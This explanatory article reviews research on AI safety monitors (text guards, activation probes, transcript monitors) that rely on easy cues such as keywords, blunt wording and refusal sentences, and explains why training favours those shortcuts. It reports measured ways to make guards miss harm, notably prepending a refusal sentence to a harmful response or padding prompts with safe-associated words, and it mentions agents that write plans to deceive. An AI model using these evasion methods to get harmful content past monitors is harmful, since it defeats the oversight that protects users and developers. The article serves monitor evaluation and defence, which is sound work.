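# AI safety monitors that rely on one conspicuous cue and miss harm elsewhere

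## What is a safety monitor, and what does it mean for one to rely on a single cue?

A safety monitor is a classifier or model that checks another AI system for harm. Some monitors read users' messages and the system's answers. Others read the system's internal computations, or the reasoning and actions of an AI agent as it works through a task. When a monitor flags something suspicious, this can trigger an automated safeguard or a review by a person, according to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction to the subject by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

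Developers use monitors to guard against misuse, where a person wants the system's help doing harm, and misalignment, where the system itself does something its developer or user did not want. Training a model to refuse harmful requests reduces misuse, but people keep finding prompts that get past the training.

A monitor usually learns to recognize harm from examples, and the harmful examples often contain an obvious sign, such as an alarming word or a bluntly worded request. A sign like this is a cue, a feature of the input that is easy to detect and correlates with the harmful label in the training data. Many monitors rely heavily on a few cues and miss harm that lacks them.

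### Three kinds of monitor

A text guard reads the text of a prompt or response and labels it safe or unsafe. Most are language models fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled examples, such as Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, which anyone can download. A general-purpose model can do the same job without special training. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, for example, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind appended each user prompt to a fixed instruction, gave both to a Gemini model and read the verdict from its reply. OpenAI's March 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking (a system card is a developer's safety report on a model) lists a conversation monitor among the safeguards against the model's use in cyberattacks. Text guards are expensive to run at scale, and checking every exchange can double the bill if the guard is about as capable as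 the model it watches.

An activation probe avoids most of that cost. As a language model processes a text, each layer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers. The model computes the activations anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe's own. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes did about as well as Gemini models reading the text, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and the work informed the probes that Google now runs in the public versions of Gemini.

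A transcript monitor is a language model that reads an agent's reasoning, its actions or both, and judges whether the agent misbehaved. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes how AI companies use such monitors on agents that work inside the company. The monitor reviews transcripts after the actions have run, and people look at whatever it flags. A company can also combine different kinds of monitor. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system with activation probes at the bottom and a model-based reviewer next. The layers above those are an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

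Many transcript monitors read the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that monitoring this text can work far better than monitoring actions and outputs alone. That advantage may shrink as models do more of their thinking without putting it into words, and Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that he and his colleagues at Anthropic have grown more worried about this. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey's team therefore thinks it is increasingly urgent to monitor the model's internal activations.

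### From a score to a verdict

A probe first produces a score, and so do most fine-tuned text guards. The simplest probe is linear. For an input of n tokens with activations x₁, …, xₙ it computes

score = σ( (w·x₁ + … + w·xₙ) / n + b )

where w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until harmful examples score near 1 and harmless ones near 0. Someone then has to pick a threshold τ, and the monitor flags every input that scores above it. A language model prompted for a plain yes or no returns the verdict directly and has no threshold to move.

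Two rates describe a monitor's performance at a given threshold τ. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs it flags, and recall is the share of harmful inputs it flags. Lowering τ never reduces either rate, so catching more harmful inputs generally means more false alarms. In most deployments, harmless inputs vastly outnumber harmful ones, so evaluators tend to fix a low FPR and measure recall at that level. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Because a threshold chosen on one set of prompts gives the same FPR only on similar traffic, Karne reset the thresholds on a second collection, and the results held.

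Suppose a monitor with a false positive rate of 1% checks 10,000 harmless inputs and 100 harmful ones. It raises 100 false alarms. If its recall is 40%, it also catches 40 of the harmful inputs and misses the other 60. A reviewer who opens all 140 flagged inputs will find harm in two out of seven.

This monitor's recall is 40%, but it looks excellent by another common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful input above a random harmless one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose the 40 caught inputs outscore all 10,000 harmless ones, and each of the 60 missed inputs outscores 9,000 of them. Of the 100 × 10,000 = 1,000,000 possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless input, the harmful input scores higher in 40 × 10,000 + 60 × 9,000 = 940,000, so the AUROC is 0.94. To catch the remaining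 60, the operator would have to lower the threshold until the monitor also flagged 1,000 harmless inputs.

If 200 of 10,000 harmless inputs scored above every harmful one and the rest scored below, AUROC would be 0.98, but recall at a 1% false positive rate (FPR) would be zero. A 1% FPR allows 100 false alarms, and all of them would come from those 200 inputs. AUROC would still be high because it averages over all thresholds, most of which no operator would use.

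In Karne's measurements, the monitor with the higher AUROC sometimes misses more harmful requests. On 647 harmful requests in indirect wording, a linear probe on Google's model Gemma-4-31B-IT had an AUROC of 0.91 and flagged 43% of them at the 1% threshold. OpenAI's text guard gpt-oss-safeguard had a lower AUROC, 0.86, but flagged 59%.

A single FPR can also mislead because false alarms may be concentrated in one group of users. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 harmless inputs come from professionals who defend computer networks, and all 100 false alarms fall on those inputs. The overall rate is still 1%, but the monitor flags half of what the defenders ask. Kramár and colleagues measure the FPR separately on several kinds of harmless traffic, including long inputs, multi-turn conversations, and hard negatives, which are harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. Cybersecurity has many hard negatives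 because a request to defend a system can look very much like a request to attack it.

### What reliance on a cue means

A claim that a monitor relies on a single cue is a claim about what causes its verdicts, which error rates do not show. The monitor relies on the cue if its verdict changes when the cue changes but the harm does not, and stays the same when the harm changes but the cue does not. A monitor that meets only the first condition uses the cue alongside other evidence. One that meets both over a wide range of inputs responds to little else. Most real monitors fall between these cases, so reliance is a matter of degree.

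Take a text guard and the word "exploit", which in computer security means code that takes advantage of a flaw. Someone asks for an exploit to break into a stranger's server. Replace the word with "working example" and the request is as harmful as before; if the guard now labels it safe, the word was carrying the verdict. Next keep the word and change the harm: a teacher asks for the history of a famous exploit that engineers patched years ago. If the guard flags the teacher as readily as the intruder, it makes little use of the rest of the sentence. A guard that responded to the word and nothing else would give these verdicts:

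| | Cue present | Cue absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful input** | flagged, correctly | passed: a miss |
| **Harmless input** | flagged: a false alarm | passed, correctly |

This guard would agree with a perfect detector of harm whenever the harm and the cue are both present or both absent. Only inputs with one but not the other can distinguish the guard from the perfect detector, so a high score on a benchmark with few such inputs doesn't show whether the guard relies on the cue.

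Karne ran two experiments that fit the causal definition. In the first, each of 647 requests appeared in three versions, from indirect to blunt, and both language models and human annotators checked that the intent stayed the same. Four text guards and three activation-based monitors all flagged more requests as the wording grew blunter. In the second, Karne left the text unchanged and computed the average difference between Qwen3Guard's activations on blunt and indirect versions, then added it to the guard's activations as it processed indirect requests that Gemma-4-31B-IT was willing to answer. The share flagged rose from 26% to 100%. A shift computed only from harmless requests had nearly as large an effect, which makes it hard to attribute the increase to information about harm in the shift.

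So wording changes Qwen3Guard's verdict even when the harm stays the same. But Qwen3Guard must also use something other than bluntness, because it still distinguished the indirect versions, where bluntness gives no help, from ordinary chat with an AUROC of 0.85.

Maps of a monitor's attention weights are weaker evidence than experiments like these. An attention probe, one of the designs that Kramár and colleagues compare, gives each token a weight and a value, then sums their products to get a score. The map leaves out the values. A token with weight 0.9 and value 0 adds nothing to the score, while a token with weight 0.1 and value 8 adds 0.8 and may decide the case. The activations at one token also carry information from earlier tokens, so a heavy weight on the last word of a prompt does not show which words mattered.

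Saliency maps have a different weakness. They colour each word by how strongly the score responds to a tiny change in the word's numerical representation. When the score is already close to 1, the function σ is nearly flat, so tiny changes to any word barely affect the score, even if deleting the word would flip the verdict. Both kinds of map also describe a single input in which harm and cue are present together. A bright patch over "exploit" is therefore to be expected whether the guard simply reacts to the word or uses it to work out what the request is for. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, raise a related caution about probes, which detect correlations rather than causal variables. A researcher may be able to read a cue off a monitor's activations even though the verdict does not depend on it. Maps and probes are good for guessing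 which cue to test, but the test itself requires an intervention.

### Two errors with one cause

A monitor that relies on a single cue both over-flags and under-flags. It raises a false alarm when the cue appears without harm, and it misses harm that appears without the cue. The natural response to a monitor that seems too strict or too lax is to adjust its threshold, which doesn't address the reliance on the cue that causes both errors.

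If a monitor relies on a single cue, lowering its threshold won't help it catch harmful inputs that lack the cue without flagging everything else. Suppose a monitor responds only to one word, which occurs in 60 of 100 harmful inputs and 80 of 10,000 harmless ones. Its recall is 60% and its false positive rate is 0.8%. The other 40 harmful inputs get the same score as 9,920 harmless ones, so any threshold low enough to catch them flags every input. On a benchmark where 95 of the 100 harmful inputs contain the word, the same monitor would have 95% recall. Its recall measures how often the benchmark's builders put the word in their harmful examples.

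False alarms are easier to notice than misses because they annoy users and go to reviewers. Most misses go unseen because reviewers look at what the monitor flagged. OpenAI and Anthropic estimate how much a transcript monitor misses using synthetic attacks, which GovAI's researchers describe as transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions. These estimates are reliable only to the extent that the cues in the synthetic attacks match those, if any, in real misbehaviour.

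It can be reasonable for a monitor to use a cue. In the example above, the word is 75 times as common among harmful inputs as among harmless ones, so seeing it multiplies the odds of harm by 75, and a monitor that ignored it would lose good evidence. An agent's written plan to hide a mistake from its user is even better evidence. A cue becomes a shortcut when the classifier uses it even though the cue can appear without the harm, or the harm without the cue. The damage depends on how often this happens and on whether the monitor also uses the rest of the input. A transcript monitor that flags written plans to deceive and also checks the commands the agent ran still has evidence to use when the agent doesn't write down a plan.

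## Why does training favour the easiest cue?

A monitor can learn to match its training labels using any feature that separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones. If nearly all the harmful prompts in a text guard's training set are bluntly worded, a guard that detects only bluntness gets nearly all the labels right. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call this shortcut learning, in which a model learns a rule that works on its training data and on test data from the same source but fails when conditions change.

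In one small example, a neural network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the shapes moved, because it had learned position. Similarly, a classifier that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals, because it had learned to recognize the hospital (from a metal token on the scan, for instance) and use the local rate of pneumonia.

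Collecting more data of the same kind does not stop a model from learning the easiest cue. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of photographs in which birds always appear against blue sky. The same photographs and labels could have come from a project to recognize blue skies, so nothing in them favours the bird. What the model learns then depends on which patterns the learning algorithm tends to find first. The paper adds that the harder the task, the more likely some accidental pattern is simpler than what the model should learn. Recognizing harm is hard in this sense because it can take knowledge of chemistry or computer security and a guess at what someone intends, whereas spotting an alarming word takes only the text.

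### Simplicity bias

Neural networks tend to learn the simplest feature that predicts the label. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a classifier's boundary needs if it uses that feature alone. A feature that is always positive for one class and negative for the other needs one piece. A feature on which the classes alternate in five bands needs four, so it is more complex.

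Shah and colleagues built datasets with one simple feature and many complex ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To test which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which broke its link with the label. Accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the simple feature, but didn't change when they shuffled all the complex features at once, even when there were 249 of them. The networks were able to learn the complex features, and reached 100% accuracy on them once the researchers removed the simple one.

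When images had a handwritten digit stacked above a photograph of a car or a truck, four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

Training can favour a simple feature even when it is less reliable than a complex one. In another dataset, the simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each complex feature allowed 100%. The networks still relied on the simple feature and reached only about 95%. They also made confident predictions when the complex features contradicted the simple one. A monitor with this flaw would confidently give a politely worded attack a low score. However, these datasets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the bias is this extreme elsewhere.

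### Gradient starvation

One explanation for this bias is gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues turned the idea into a general theory in *Gradient Starvation* (2020).

Most classifiers learn by reducing a loss, a number that measures how badly their scores fit the labels. Let y be +1 for a harmful example and −1 for a harmless one, and let s be the raw score, the input to the squeezing function σ. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is then

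loss = ln(1 + e^(−ys))

Gradient descent repeatedly changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss. For this loss, the slope with respect to the raw score has size σ(−ys), which is 0.5 at a score of 0 and 0.0067, about 75 times smaller, at a score of 5 in the right direction. So once one feature has given an example a good score, that example barely changes any of the weights, including those on features the model has yet to learn.

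A classifier with two weights shows the effect. Suppose every training input is y(3, 1), so harmful inputs are (3, 1) and harmless ones are (−3, −1). The first coordinate is the cue and the second is the harm itself. Either one predicts the label perfectly, but the cue is three times as large. Logistic regression, the simplest linear classifier, computes the raw score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and here starts with both weights at zero. Training then goes as follows:

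1. For every training example, ys = 3w₁ + w₂.
2. Each step of size η adds 3η·σ(−ys) to w₁ and η·σ(−ys) to w₂.
3. Since both weights start at zero and always grow in the ratio 3 to 1, they equal (3c, c) for some number c that rises during training.
4. On a harmful training input, the cue contributes 3c × 3 = 9c to the raw score and the harm contributes c × 1 = c.

The cue therefore supplies nine tenths of the score. Its size counts twice, because a larger input also earns a larger weight. If training stops at c = 0.5, the weights are (1.5, 0.5) and the classifier gives these scores:

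| Input | Coordinates | Raw score | Score after σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, cue present | (3, 1) | 5 | 0.993 |
| Harmful, cue absent | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Harmful, cue points to "harmless" | (−3, 1) | −4 | 0.018 |
| Harmless, cue points to "harmful" | (3, −1) | 4 | 0.982 |

When the cue is absent, the classifier still favours the correct answer, but its raw score is a tenth of what it is with the cue present, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.9 misses the harm. If the cue indicates the wrong answer, the classifier gives that answer with high confidence.

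If the cue is removed from the training data, the inputs become y(0, 1). After the same number of small steps, w₂ reaches 2.6 instead of 0.5, and the harmful input scores 0.93, which is above the threshold. Training with the cue therefore leaves the harm coordinate's weight about four fifths smaller. Training for longer with the cue present corrects this very slowly. For harm without the cue to score 0.9, c must rise from 0.5 to about 2.2. Because the slope shrinks exponentially, reaching 2.2 takes some 23 million times as many steps as reaching 0.5.

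Pezeshki and colleagues define starvation similarly, saying that one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained model's response to the second. They prove that this happens in a simplified model of a wide neural network when two features of unequal strength overlap in the training examples.

A further experiment tested the idea on coloured handwritten digits, which a network had to sort into two groups, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. Colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the best possible accuracy from shape was 75%. Standard training gave 91.1% accuracy in training and 23.7% on the test images. The same kind of network reached 73.0% on grey versions of the images, so it could learn shape when colour was missing.

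Adding a penalty on large raw scores raised test accuracy to 68.4%. The penalty stops the network from driving the loss towards zero with colour alone, so some gradient remains for learning shape. The network still learned colour, but it also learned shape. This is good evidence for the mechanism but weaker evidence for the remedy, because the researchers used the test images to choose the penalty's strength.

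Starvation can also be useful when the dominant feature is as reliable in use as in training, because ignoring the weaker features protects a model from fitting noise. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the harmful case with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in each position. A network that learns to follow the arrows gets every position right, so it has almost no loss left from which to learn chess. They consider the arrows harmless in themselves and see the problem as the network's failure to learn chess.

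### When the cue is less reliable than the harm

The cue in the two-weight example was perfect, but real cues have exceptions. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). In the paper's synthetic data, the intended feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, while the shortcut agreed only 85% of the time but was 64 times as large. Networks with nonlinear layers relied on the shortcut more than a statistically optimal classifier would, and deeper networks relied on it more. An image network also relied more on the larger of two coloured shapes, even when that shape's colour predicted the label less reliably.

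Linear activation probes may also favour shortcuts. Linear models were nearly unbiased in these experiments, but *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a strong bias in one. Each input had 300 coordinates. One was the label itself, another was a shortcut that was ten times as large and agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the other 298 were noise. After training on 1,000 examples, the model classified all of them correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

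Puli and colleagues trace this to the kind of solution gradient descent finds. When a linear model can classify every training example correctly, gradient descent moves towards the smallest weights that do so by a fixed margin. A large cue needs only a small weight. Even when the model also has to memorize the hundred or so exceptions from their noise, its weights are smaller overall than if it had relied on the label coordinate.

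The two results are consistent. In the data of Hermann and colleagues, the classes overlap and there are no spare noise coordinates, so a linear model cannot memorize the exceptions and has to weigh both features properly. A language model's activations typically have thousands of coordinates, so even a linear probe trained on a few thousand examples is closer to the second case, in which it can memorize the exceptions and still rely too heavily on the easier cue.

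### Feature strength

Size and number of cuts are easy to measure in artificial data. In text, nobody can tell in advance whether politeness is "simpler" than dishonesty, so researchers have measured simplicity by making features compete. They took 37 features, from language and capital letters to lying and harmful advice, and trained classifiers on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model from Alibaba.

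Each contest started with two features that always occurred together in the training passages. For example, one class was Spanish computer code and the other was English prose. The researchers then tested the classifier on Spanish prose and English code, where language and content indicate different labels. They averaged the raw scores on these two kinds of passage to get a margin, which shows whether the classifier relied on language or content, and how strongly. In this contest, the classifier relied on language.

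Feature strength is a single number for each feature, chosen so that

margin of A over B ≈ strength of A − strength of B

A feature's strength works like a chess rating, in that the gap between two features' strengths predicts which one wins. To test this, the researchers left out one pair of features at a time, estimated the strengths from all the other pairs and predicted which feature in the missing pair would win. The feature with the higher estimated strength won 92.4% of the time when they fine-tuned the whole model and 96.5% when they trained a linear probe.

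Language and leetspeak (spelling that replaces letters with digits), which both affect the whole passage, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy (here, going along with a user's false claim) were among the weakest. So if a difference in style always coincides with harm in a monitor's training data, the monitor will probably learn the style.

How much a probe relies on a feature depends closely on how far that feature shifts the model's average activations. In the two-weight example, if the cue shifts them by 3 and the harm by 1, in perpendicular directions, training gives weights proportional to (3, 1). On an input where the cue and the harm disagree, (3, −1), the raw score is proportional to 9 − 1 = 8. This is the difference between the squares of the two shifts, so each feature's influence on the score is roughly proportional to the square of its shift.

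Making the weaker feature more extreme reversed the result in only one of the 663 contests between probes. Lying, for instance, still lost even when the researchers rewrote passages so that every sentence was a blatant lie.

Fine-tuned classifiers were easier to influence than probes. More extreme examples reversed 58% of the nearly tied contests between features. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved a fine-tuned classifier towards it, but barely moved a probe. The two methods also ranked features differently, so a cue that is easy for a probe may be harder for a fine-tuned text guard.

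A single number per feature does not fully predict which feature a model will learn. A model fine-tuned to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned to use mood. When the classes were changed to confident, sad passages and hedged, happy ones, it learned to use confidence. The tests also used features that coincided perfectly. Real training data usually has some exceptions, and each one provides more gradient for learning the weaker feature, so the stronger feature should prevail less often in practice.

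### Pretraining and scale

Researchers still have no general way to predict which cue will be easy for a pretrained language model to learn. Geirhos and colleagues left the question open in 2020, and *Sometimes less is more* (2026) notes that availability remains hard to define uniquely in mathematical terms. Researchers have measured availability by, for example, the length of a feature's shortest description or how well a linear probe can read the feature from an untrained network.

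One possible reason is that language models learn simple patterns before complex ones. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, they learn the frequencies of short word sequences early in training and more complex structure later. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes the same order within single examples, where the loss drops as soon as the model recognizes a familiar phrase, even if it has not learned the deeper meaning. Some easy cues are also ones a person would not think to check. Experiments in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) show that language models can learn accidental links between a sentence's grammatical pattern and its subject area.

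Pretraining could make harm easier for a monitor to learn. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the data. A pretrained model already contains much of what a complex rule needs, so the rule adds less to the description and the model can learn it from fewer examples. By the same argument, pretraining could also make complex accidental patterns easier to learn, and the evidence that it is enough to stop models relying on easy cues is weak. Geirhos and colleagues cite BERT, an early pretrained language model, which did better than chance at picking the right argument by looking for the word "not". Hermann and colleagues found that image networks still relied on backgrounds after pretraining on a large collection of photographs.

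Larger models learn accidental cues too. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, studied Tülu 3, a family of chat models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters that share the same fine-tuning data. In that data, for example, the phrase "Write a Python function" tended to come before answers that gave code with no introduction. The researchers added such cues to new prompts and measured how much the answers changed. All three sizes had learned the cues, and the smallest followed them most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size.

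Those are chat models, so the evidence about monitors is indirect, but their failures can closely resemble a monitor's false alarms. Murray and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a harmless programming request containing words such as "invoice" and "voucher", and accused the user of trying to get at financial data.

The feature-strength experiments give more direct evidence, which differs by type of monitor. When the researchers repeated the contests for safety-related features on a 27-billion-parameter model, harmful advice competed much more strongly in fine-tuned classifiers, while lying and sycophancy gained less. Probes benefited less from the larger model. They ranked features in almost the same order on Qwen3-1.7B as on Qwen3-32B, which is 19 times as large.

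## Which cues do text guards rely on?

Researchers have found text guards relying on individual words, on sentences that refuse a request, and on how bluntly a request is worded. Most of the experiments change one of these cues, keep the harm the same, and count how many verdicts change. The effect varies widely between cues and between guards.

### Keywords

Language models write much of the data that guards learn from, and their harmless and harmful prompts tend to differ in style. In the training data of WildGuard, an open guard from the Allen Institute for AI, harmless prompts are often questions and harmful ones are often commands. To find the words that carry this difference, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, ranked words by their local mutual information with each label:

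LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log( p(y | w) / p(y) )

Here w is a word and y is a label, safe or harmful. The first factor, p(w, y), is how often the word and the label occur together. The logarithm compares how common the label is where the word appears, p(y | w), with how common it is overall, p(y).

Because of the first factor, the ranking tends to place common words above rare ones that predict the label better. Suppose half of all the words in the data come from safe prompts. A word that makes up 2% of the text, with 80% of its uses in safe prompts, scores 0.016 × ln 1.6 ≈ 0.0075. A word that makes up 0.01% of the text and predicts the label perfectly, because it appears only in safe prompts, scores 0.0001 × ln 2 ≈ 0.00007, about a hundred times less.

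In WildGuard's training data, the five words most strongly associated with the safe label are all typical of questions (the question mark counts as a word). Words associated with the safe label make up 33% of the average safe prompt in that data, but under 10% of the average harmful prompt.

The ranking describes only the data, so Tasawong and colleagues also tested two guards, WildGuard and NVIDIA's NemoGuard. They first gave each guard strings of up to 100 words from its list of words associated with harmful prompts. The strings made no request, so any flag counted as a false alarm. Both guards generally flagged more strings as the number of words grew, and flagged these strings more often than strings drawn from their whole vocabulary. This shows that vocabulary affects the guards, but it's hard to say whether a string of words typical of harmful prompts should be labeled harmless.

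In the second test, the researchers appended up to 100 safe-associated words to 683 harmful prompts. WildGuard missed as many as 20 of the prompts and NemoGuard as many as 135. Without added words, the guards' recall on the same benchmark was 99.2% and 94.2%, so they would have missed about 5 and 40 of the prompts anyway. The added words therefore account for roughly 15 of WildGuard's misses (2% of the prompts) and 95 of NemoGuard's (14%).

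Tasawong and colleagues also compared WildGuard's precision, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, across six benchmarks. Precision was highest (98.4%) on XSTest, whose harmless prompts contain almost as many safe-associated words as in the training data, and lowest (39.9%) on OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts contain about half as many. However, precision also depends on how many harmless prompts a benchmark includes. A guard that mainly counted words would have missed most of XSTest's harmful prompts, in which 36% of words are safe-associated and only 14% are harmful-associated, but WildGuard caught 91.5% of them.

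Most of the guards that researchers have tested rarely flag a harmless, ordinary sentence just because it contains an alarming word. Karne ran Qwen3Guard on 250 harmless XSTest prompts that contain such a word, like "kill" in a question about how to kill a computer process. The guard flagged one of them (0.4%).

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks on AI systems. When prompts contained three such words, WildGuard flagged 2.7% of them, Qwen3Guard 3.5%, Granite 10.6% and ShieldGemma none. When prompts contained only one, none of the four guards flagged more than 1.8%. These percentages represent small counts, with Qwen3Guard's 3.5% equal to four prompts.

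Even when a guard reacts to a word, an apparent false alarm may be due to the benchmark's label. *GLiGuard* (2026), which describes a guard of the same name, lists false alarms set off by figurative uses of words such as "charge" and "punish". But in a notable share of the guard's apparent false alarms, the prompt mentions something like poisoning or a planned theft, so flagging it is defensible.

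A guard that ignored alarming words altogether would lose real evidence of harm. When Tasawong and colleagues subtracted an estimate of these words' effect from WildGuard's scores, the guard raised fewer false alarms but missed more harmful prompts. The keyword tests also don't cleanly show whether a guard relies on a shortcut, because adding dozens of words to a prompt may change its meaning.

### Trigger words, position and topic in defences against prompt attacks

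Single words matter more in filters against prompt injection, an attack in which text from a user or a retrieved document overrides the developer's instructions. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, ran five of these filters on the 113 NotInject prompts that contain three trigger words. All the prompts are harmless, but the filters flagged between 11.5% and 87.6% of them.

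The researchers then removed the trigger words and ran the filters again. ProtectAI's filter flagged 23.8% of the prompts, down from 53.9%, and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged 1.7%, down from 11.5%, so the words caused most of their false alarms. The rate for a filter from the company deepset barely changed, from 87.6% to 86.7%. That filter flags most inputs, including 65.9% of ordinary harmless ones.

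Li and colleagues also studied chat models fine-tuned with StruQ or SecAlign, two methods that teach a model to ignore injected instructions. These models are not monitors, but they learn from similar data, in which attacks often come late in the prompt. The researchers put two harmless exam questions in each prompt. After StruQ training, Llama 3 refused 6% of the questions placed first and 90% of those placed second. The original model refused 0.5% and 4%, respectively.

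The evidence that these defences depend on topic is weaker. Llama 3's average accuracy on three sets of reasoning questions fell from 31.6% to 12.8% after StruQ training. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to topics missing from the training data, but they had no comparison set of familiar topics, so the fine-tuning may instead have damaged the model's reasoning.

Broader training data can replace one shortcut with a more complicated one. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested StruQ and SecAlign on 61 harmless samples with trigger words. With StruQ, the model refused about 70% of the samples in any context. With SecAlign, whose training data included harmless security documents labelled safe, it refused only 3% to 7% in general contexts but 45% to 65% in texts about security. The sample is small, but SecAlign had apparently trained the model to refuse when trigger words appeared in a text about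 security.

All of these experiments measure false alarms. They suggest that the defences would also miss attacks that lack the usual words or appear in an unusual position, but they don't measure how often.

### Refusal sentences

Guards that check a model's responses can use a different cue, the wording of a refusal. A response that turns down a harmful request is normally safe and usually includes a sentence of refusal. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) counted how often refusals and harm labels occur together in two training sets: WildGuardMix, used to train WildGuard, and GR-Train, used to train GuardReasoner, a guard that writes out its reasoning before its verdict.

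| Response to a harmful prompt | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses, labelled unharmful | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refuses, labelled harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Complies, labelled unharmful | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Complies, labelled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

The imbalance is consistent with how developers often build such data. They collect harmless responses from models trained to refuse and harmful ones from models without that training, which leaves few responses that contain both a refusal and harmful content.

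A guard that labels every refusal unharmful and every other response harmful would get 89% of these WildGuardMix labels right and 93% of those in GR-Train. No refusal in these WildGuardMix examples is labeled harmful, so they don't teach a guard that a response can contain a refusal and still be harmful.

To test whether guards had learned this rule, Feng and colleagues took 282 harmful responses from WildGuard's test set and added a short sentence to the start of each, leaving the harmful content unchanged. They tried three refusal sentences and, as controls, three sentences that refuse nothing: one introduced the answer, one mentioned safety and one stated an unrelated fact. For each set of three, the flip rate is the share of all 282 responses that a guard flagged at first but passed after at least one of the additions.

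| Guard | Training data | Recall before | Flipped by a refusal | Flipped by a control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | undisclosed | 64.2% | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | undisclosed | 62.4% | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | undisclosed | 76.6% | 8.9% | 5.0% |
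| Qwen3Guard 8B | undisclosed | 81.2% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | derived from Aegis2 | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard initially flagged only 67.4% of the responses, so a flip rate of 37.7% means it stopped flagging more than half of the responses it had correctly caught. One of the three refusal sentences was enough to produce the whole effect. But for the 8B versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, the flip rate was only about two percentage points higher with a refusal than with a control sentence.

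The cue also works in other positions. With the refusal at the end of the response, the flip rate was 19.6% for WildGuard and 10.6% for Llama Guard 3 8B. On a second test set, these rates were 59.4% and 23.9%. Feng and colleagues used the control sentences only at the start, so adding any sentence at the end may have caused some of these flips. In the three guard families with two sizes, the smaller guard's flip rate was 6 to 7.5 percentage points higher on average.

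WildGuard responds to the meaning of the refusal as well as to its words. A fragment that mentioned the request without refusing it flipped no verdicts, while a shortened refusal flipped 4.6% and the full refusal flipped 21.4%. The cue is therefore more abstract than a keyword, and a list of suspicious words would not reveal it.

The guards' use of the shortcut is partly separate from their ability to recognize refusals. WildGuard gives a separate verdict on whether a response refuses, so Feng and colleagues could check whether it was mistaking the whole response for a refusal. When an added sentence flipped the harm verdict, it also changed the refusal verdict from "complies" to "refuses" in 62% of cases. For Qwen3Guard 8B, the figure was 19%. Switching off a small part of each network reduced the use of the shortcut without much harm to the ability to recognize refusals.

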